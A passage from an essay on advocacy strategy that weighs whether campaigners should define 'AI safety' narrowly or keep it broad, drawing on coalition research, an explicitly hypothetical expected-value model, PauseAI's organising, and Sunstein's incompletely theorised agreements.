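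The comparison is only suggestive, since it involves one organisation working on different subjects with different colleagues. But it makes sense, because in 2019 BEUC could still hope that the group's recommendations on regulation would include what it had failed to get into the guidelines. By the time it resigned in September 2022, the gas and nuclear criteria were already law.

Together with the survey evidence, this suggests that precision itself does little damage. The damage comes mostly from what the definition includes and from leaving the losing side less hope of getting its way later.

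A coalition may also split around the time someone defines its term, for reasons that have little to do with the definition. In *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Garic and Leifeld (2025) studied the British debate on COVID-19 by coding statements in three national newspapers, 523 from March 2020 and 1,631 from that October and November. At first most organisations were searching for solutions and often endorsed the same ones, even across party lines. They then divided into smaller groups over which solutions worked best, and these groups combined into two opposing coalitions.

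This happened without anyone defining a rallying term. A coalition on AI could divide in the same way when its members move from warning about a danger to choosing remedies, and people might blame the split on a definition written at that time. Garic and Leifeld base their three stages on two short periods in one country, so the pattern may not be general.

### The coalitions nobody recorded

We know about these coalitions largely because their members argued in public. If a union and a church agree in private on what they mean by "fair" before writing to a minister, researchers will find little trace of it. Missing such cases makes defining a term look more dangerous than it is. The record also lacks groups that never joined forces because somebody insisted on a definition at the first meeting, which makes defining a term look safer than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The table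 may lack dissolved coalitions for a similar reason, since fewer people remain to describe a movement after it disappears.

Larger datasets can have the same gap. Bernauer and colleagues could count only treaties that governments had concluded, so their data would leave out a failure like the cloning treaty. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello complain that research on ambiguous ideas rarely includes failures alongside successes. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2019) found little systematic evidence on how coalitions form.

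A dozen cases are also too few to test five explanations properly, especially since the cases overlap. The European Commission, for example, had a leading part in four of them. Whether a coalition "fractured" or "survived" is partly a matter of judgment, and counting the AI Act as a survival would lend more support to the view that definitions are harmless.

### Governments that write down what they agree

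Many parties that govern together first negotiate a written agreement, and these agreements provide the nearest thing to a large test of how clarity affects coalitions. *Coalition Agreements as Control Devices* (Klüver, Bäck and Krauss, 2023) examines 229 of them from 24 European countries between 1945 and 2015. The agreements could limit conflict effectively only when the parties had used them to settle the issues they disagreed on.

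Such agreements also seem to help governments last. In *Stability Through Control?*, Krauss planned to use data on about 400 cabinets in 25 countries to test whether longer agreements reduce the risk of early collapse. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New article by Svenja Krauss published by West European Politics* reports the published finding that coalition agreements make cabinets more stable.

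This is good evidence against a general rule that clarity breaks coalitions. Trust could explain part of the effect, because parties that trust each other may both write fuller agreements and stay together longer. Governing parties also lose ministries if they leave, while the NGOs on the EU's panel gave up only an advisory role.

A wider agenda may also help. *Working through the issues* (2016), a study of 299 European coalition governments, found that ideological disagreement raised the risk of collapse when the parties had campaigned on only a few issues. One plausible reason is that parties with many concerns can trade concessions across them. The 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration gave its supporters more to trade than a treaty on cloning could.

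Research on lobbying suggests that a coalition's mix of members matters as well as their number. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) argues that different kinds of groups, such as businesses and NGOs, find it difficult to cooperate and risk their reputations by doing so, but can show policymakers that different interests agree. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed US federal rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan coalitions as such. A definition that drives out a coalition's only union could therefore do more damage than one that drives out three similar think tanks.

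The organisations in that study had also signed a joint comment on a particular rule, so a varied coalition can still make a specific demand.

None of these researchers measured how vague a coalition's main term was and then followed the coalition to see if it lasted. Someone could do this by collecting every joint letter that campaign groups sent to a legislature in one year, rating how clearly each letter defined its terms, and checking five years later which signatories still worked together. The sample would include coalitions that lasted without attracting attention, but it would still miss groups that never agreed to sign.

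## Should AI safety split its term?

Defining "AI safety" in a bill may lose votes, and leaving it undefined may let others use the law for other purposes. Advocates can compare the two risks by multiplying the bill's chance of passing by the good it would do if it passed, with and without a definition.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a legislator who worries about losing control of AI is choosing between two drafts of a bill. (The numbers here are imaginary.) The vague draft tells developers to make powerful models "safe" without defining the word. Parents, unions and privacy groups support it, so it has an 80% chance of passing. But the regulator might spend its budget checking chatbots for rude language, and there is only a one-third chance that it will apply the law as the legislator intended. If a law that works as intended is worth 1, the vague draft is worth 0.8 × 1/3,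 or about 0.27.

The defined draft lists the tests for loss of control that developers must run. It has a 30% chance of passing, but the regulator would always apply it as intended, so it is worth 0.30, slightly more than the vague draft. Changing one assumption can reverse this result or widen the gap.

| What changes | Vague draft | Defined draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| The regulator has a one-half chance of applying the vague law as intended | 0.40 | 0.30 |
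| The definition attracts new supporters, who raise the defined draft's chance of passing to 45% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| A misapplied law does harm worth 0.2, for example by blocking a better one | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| A misapplied law still does good worth 0.5, for example by protecting children | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The new supporters might be computer scientists who would not endorse a vague bill, or companies whose lawyers want to know what the law requires. The last row shows how two advocates could agree on every probability and still disagree about the definition. Someone who cares only about extinction gains nothing from a law that protects children, while a parent may prefer the misapplied law to the intended one.

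Environmental treaties with exact targets had about 30% fewer ratifications than other treaties, which is some evidence of how much support a definition loses. The same proportional drop from the vague draft's 80% chance of passing would give the defined draft a 56% chance, putting it far ahead in the overall comparison. But ratifying a treaty is not much like passing a bill, so this suggests only weakly that the 30% chance assumed for the defined draft is pessimistic. The result depends just as much on how often officials apply a vague law as its drafters intended, which nobody seems to have measured.

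The model also leaves out time. A defeated bill can come back, as SB 1047 did in the milder form of SB 53. If the defined draft had two independent 30% chances of passing, it would have a 51% chance of passing at least once. But the second attempt might come too late if AI is advancing quickly, and groups that left over the first draft may not return.

### The case for splitting

One reason to split the term is that drastic measures may need supporters who understand the danger. An AI safety advocate argued this in an online discussion in 2026. The advocate thinks the most helpful policies would be ones like an international pause negotiated with China, or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight of the specialised chips that run AI. The advocate believes politicians will not adopt such policies unless they have a fairly accurate picture of superintelligence. In the advocate's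 experience, listeners keep imagining a better chatbot instead of a system that could outmanoeuvre its opponents, and talking about present harms mostly distracts them. The advocate would feel differently if good policies were already politically feasible and only needed a bigger coalition.

The best reply is that most supporters of a policy don't need to be able to explain it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes write that in PauseAI, their international campaign group, policy experts brief politicians on the danger while many constituents show that voters care. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think earlier moratoria, such as one on human cloning, did not need a strong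 constituency, though the UN's cloning talks produced only a non-binding declaration.

This answers the objection better for passing a measure than for keeping it in force. If a limit on chips starts to slow medical research, people who supported it because of concerns about chatbots will have little reason to accept the slowdown.

Another argument for splitting the term is that other people can capture a loosely defined cause. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Leicht argued in September 2025 that many policies would satisfy a public that wants AI regulation without making much progress on safety in the narrow sense. A politician who hears only that voters are worried can pick one of those. Leicht also expects a mass movement to drift towards causes that are easier to campaign on, such as inequality, discrimination and the environment. Road safety campaigners can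 move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall that way, so leaders of an AI safety movement would find it hard to justify a change of demands to their members.

But Leicht would rather have many narrow organisations than a mass movement with a better definition. Each would speak for a particular group, such as artists on copyright or young people on sexual abuse material. That would split the coalition by issue, but the groups could still support one another's bills.

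In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a reader passed on a more alarming version of the argument, that whoever gathers public support for stopping AI may lose control of that support to more skilful politicians. The reader's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies could likewise set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a place on the panel that approves research, and block everyone else's research. PauseAI answered that a precise demand makes tampering easier to notice. Another reader thought that companies would race less even in such a cartel than in an open market.

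A definition would only partly solve this problem, because a company can also shape an exact rule to suit itself. The conservation groups that left the EU's sustainable finance panel thought this had happened to the taxonomy, even though it contained hundreds of detailed thresholds. But a definition does at least give outsiders something to check the regulator's actions against.

Opponents can also attack a broad cause through its least popular part, as critics of "woke AI" did in 2024. Some safety advocates think this has already happened under the Trump administration. But a narrower term would not protect the cause from supporters who embarrass it. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted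 in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. The embarrassment came from existential risk, the narrow meaning of safety, rather than from bias or chatbots.

A sharply defined cause may even be easier to attack. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on political donations, Leicht warns that when a few similar organisations represent AI safety, opponents can easily characterise it and raise money against it. He wants more groups, with different politics, to make the case in their own terms. A national security hawk and a left-wing populist could then both support tests for dangerous models while disagreeing about most other issues.

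Nate Soares has a different complaint, that "safety" misleads people about the goal. Some people hear the term and think it would be enough to build an AI that is safe but useless, or that nobody should ever take a risk. Soares wants AI to make the long-term future go very well, and sees avoiding disaster as only part of that. Following Yudkowsky, Soares would call an advanced system "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Few voters would recognise this as safety, so a campaigner who adopted the definition would have to explain it at length. Soares prefers the word "alignment", but admits that its meaning is drifting too, so changing terms may make the goal clearer for only a few years.

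### The case for keeping it broad

Most of the people who might support AI laws are worried about something other than extinction. In Seismic's message test, existential risk was the least compelling theme overall. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the field leads with its least mobilising message. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organiser for PauseAI in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. If that is true of a group whose public message is about extinction, the share is probably higher among people who only tell pollsters they want AI regulation.

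Protests about superintelligence alone have also been small. A march outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, which he sees as a group of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account, and he thinks people who fear extinction are worried about the same group.

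Specialists also lack the power to win alone. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (2025), a study by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel for the research group Social Change Lab, found that most AI safety advocacy had been led by experts and was "disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). The experts' gains have also been easy to undo. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act.

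Social Change Lab's research does not quite support keeping the term vague, though. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, the group complained that protests about AI are "disparate and localized" and have not come together as the climate movement did. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing the heating of the planet. She wondered whether people concerned about AI could ever agree on a goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one. Her lesson from climate campaigning is that a movement with varied members and tactics should still have a fairly definite aim.

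Leicht replies that a broad alliance can block what its safety faction wants. His example in *The Flood* is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published as a draft in 2026. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced models and increased funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements did not discuss the draft's merits for safety and linked federal preemption to murders and school shootings.

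Leicht thinks the alliance that had defeated the moratorium on state laws helps explain this. Child safety groups and unions would never give up state laws in return for tests on advanced models, so a safety group that wanted to keep them as allies could hardly accept the deal. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral. He also concedes that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway and that a better offer might come later. The alliance therefore probably didn't prevent a law from passing in this case, but it made bargaining harder for its members.

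Public support is also less useful if it looks manufactured. In Leicht's view, the opposition to the moratorium persuaded senators because they believed it was genuine. If senators learn that safety organisations recruited their callers, they may stop treating the calls as a sign of what other voters think. This is a good reason not to fake a movement, but a weaker reason not to ask people to call, since unions and churches do that openly all the time.

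Finally, present harms matter whether or not addressing them helps prevent extinction. Transformer mentions women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Someone who wants "safety" to include these harms is not necessarily confused about the term or trying to take it over.

Splitting the term need not mean neglecting these people. A specialist in unfair lending needs different skills from a specialist in biological weapons, and each may do better work in a separate organisation. But a separate name does not guarantee funding. When the British government narrowed its institute's remit, it left out work on bias. Before agreeing to a new definition, people whose concerns it would exclude can reasonably ask who will fund their work.

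### Agreeing on a demand and not on the reasons

People with different reasons can sometimes avoid choosing between a vague word and a narrow one by agreeing on something more specific than either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how participants in legal disputes who disagree about abstract principles move to something more particular, where they can agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it without settling the principles. For example, two judges might both rule that a city must allow a demonstration, although one thinks free speech protects democracy and the other thinks it protects personal freedom.

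*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes a second kind of incomplete agreement, in which people agree on an abstraction and leave the particulars open. Agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people write a constitution together, while agreement on particular practices helps them live under it. People who campaign together for "AI safety" have an abstract agreement, whereas the senators who voted 99 to 1 agreed on a particular result. An abstract phrase is riskier in a campaign than in a constitution, because courts can usually decide later what the phrase requires in a constitution, but a campaign has nobody whose ruling its members would accept.

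*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to the divide between people who study AI's present harms and people who study its long-term risks. Stix and Maas recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect elections now and the second so that society can still think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive. They see similar opportunities in military AI, in norms about publishing research that others could misuse, and in limits on technology that lets the authorities steer people's behaviour.

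They also offer three historical examples. In one, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In another, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy. Three examples chosen to illustrate an argument cannot show how often unity works, but the missile case fits the idea that people should unite behind specific goals.

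Stix and Maas acknowledge that members may not know when their agreement will break down, because they have never discussed what divides them. The alliance against the moratorium had this problem with the Great American AI Act. A quick agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, members may agree only on a vague principle, for example that developers should ensure responsible AI. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since it hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They would prefer an agreement on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

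Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Its main proposal is to pause the training of the most advanced models. Supporters have included artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes, although most of the leaders mainly fear extinction.

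The rule suits a pause well because stopping work on more powerful models could delay mass unemployment as well as superintelligence. It suits other problems less well. Scammers can make deepfakes with existing models, so a pause in training would not stop them. Members may also disagree about when to end the pause. A researcher might want to end it once developers can control their systems, while an illustrator might want it to last as long as AI can copy a style.

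PauseAI, the international federation, is a separate organisation and is stricter about its message. Local chapters must follow a common charter, and the centre can revoke their right to use the name, which should reduce drift. Da Rui and Fournes also organise around a pause, but they call it an instrument for preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it appeared. The federation's controls may not make that switch any easier, because people who have spent years campaigning for a pause may feel betrayed if their leaders drop it. Leicht points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not easily turn them to another.

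In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. According to the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI cited the leaders' attacks on people's character, so the break is not evidence that open membership failed. One commenter there worried that if the movement accepted only people who fear extinction, it could lose allies who want a pause because of job losses, surveillance or the concentration of power.

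### Defining terms in the law but not on the banner

Campaigners can also keep a loose term for their marches and put exact definitions in their bills. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, and campaigners didn't have to put those numbers in their slogans. This division seems sensible because only regulators need a threshold.

A vague term, however, postpones the argument until somebody writes the bill. Supporters who then discover that their concern is missing from it may leave when the campaign needs them most. Senator Blackburn abandoned the compromise on state AI laws partly because of its wording. A coalition could reduce this risk by asking each group, before drafting starts, for the least it would accept.

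Drafters could also give each concern its own section and definition, so that a bill has one test for chatbots that talk to children and another for models that might escape control. Each group would then know what it was getting. The EU has done something similar with its three labels for investment funds. But a longer bill gives opponents more to object to, and legislators can trade away one section to save the rest.

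A separate name for the narrow meaning, such as "x-safety", is useful in a grant application or a job advertisement, where readers need to know which problem the work addresses. It is less useful for legislation, because the politicians and journalists who still say "AI safety" would do the most damage by misunderstanding the term.

### Is deliberate vagueness dishonest?

Deliberate vagueness is open to objection even when it works. Suppose an organiser who fears extinction invites a mother to join a campaign for AI safety. He knows she is thinking of her son's chatbot, and he plans to count her as a supporter of a bill that does not cover chatbots. Everything he tells her may be true, but he is relying on a misunderstanding he could easily correct, and she is lending her name to something she did not choose.

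One defence of a vague term is that everybody knows political slogans are loose. People who join a march for justice don't expect all the other marchers to want the same law. This defence is reasonable when people know roughly what the others want, as they did when the moratorium came to a vote. It is a poor defence of the organiser, who knows that the mother does not know what the others want. In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch says he does not mean to introduce "some new kind of deception that people don't already do", which partly concedes that the practice is deceptive.

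A bolder defence is that a small deception is justified if it helps prevent extinction. But people in many movements believe the stakes justify deception, and they can't all be right. Getting caught would also be especially damaging for AI safety, because outsiders already doubt its motives. In a survey of AI safety experts that Transformer describes, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the related point that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives tends to lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power.

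A fair test is whether the organiser would be willing to tell the mother what he is doing. Critch's practice passes, because he would be willing to tell an alliance's members that they may mean different things. PauseAI US's rule can pass too, since recruits learn what the demand is before agreeing to it.

John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI, is a harder case. His main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer in an interview that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning that he appeals to people worried about their children or about data centres. Whether this is fair to the parents depends on whether he also tells them that extinction is his main concern, and whether he would help with their problem even if doing so did nothing to prevent extinction.

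A campaign that is open about its members' different concerns will probably lose some of them. A few parents may leave when they hear that the person next to them expects AI to kill everyone. But the campaign would probably have lost many of them anyway once they read the bill, and by then they would have had a reason to feel cheated. An organiser can take a minute at the start of a meeting to say that some people came because of their children and others because they fear extinction, and to say which of those problems the bill would address.
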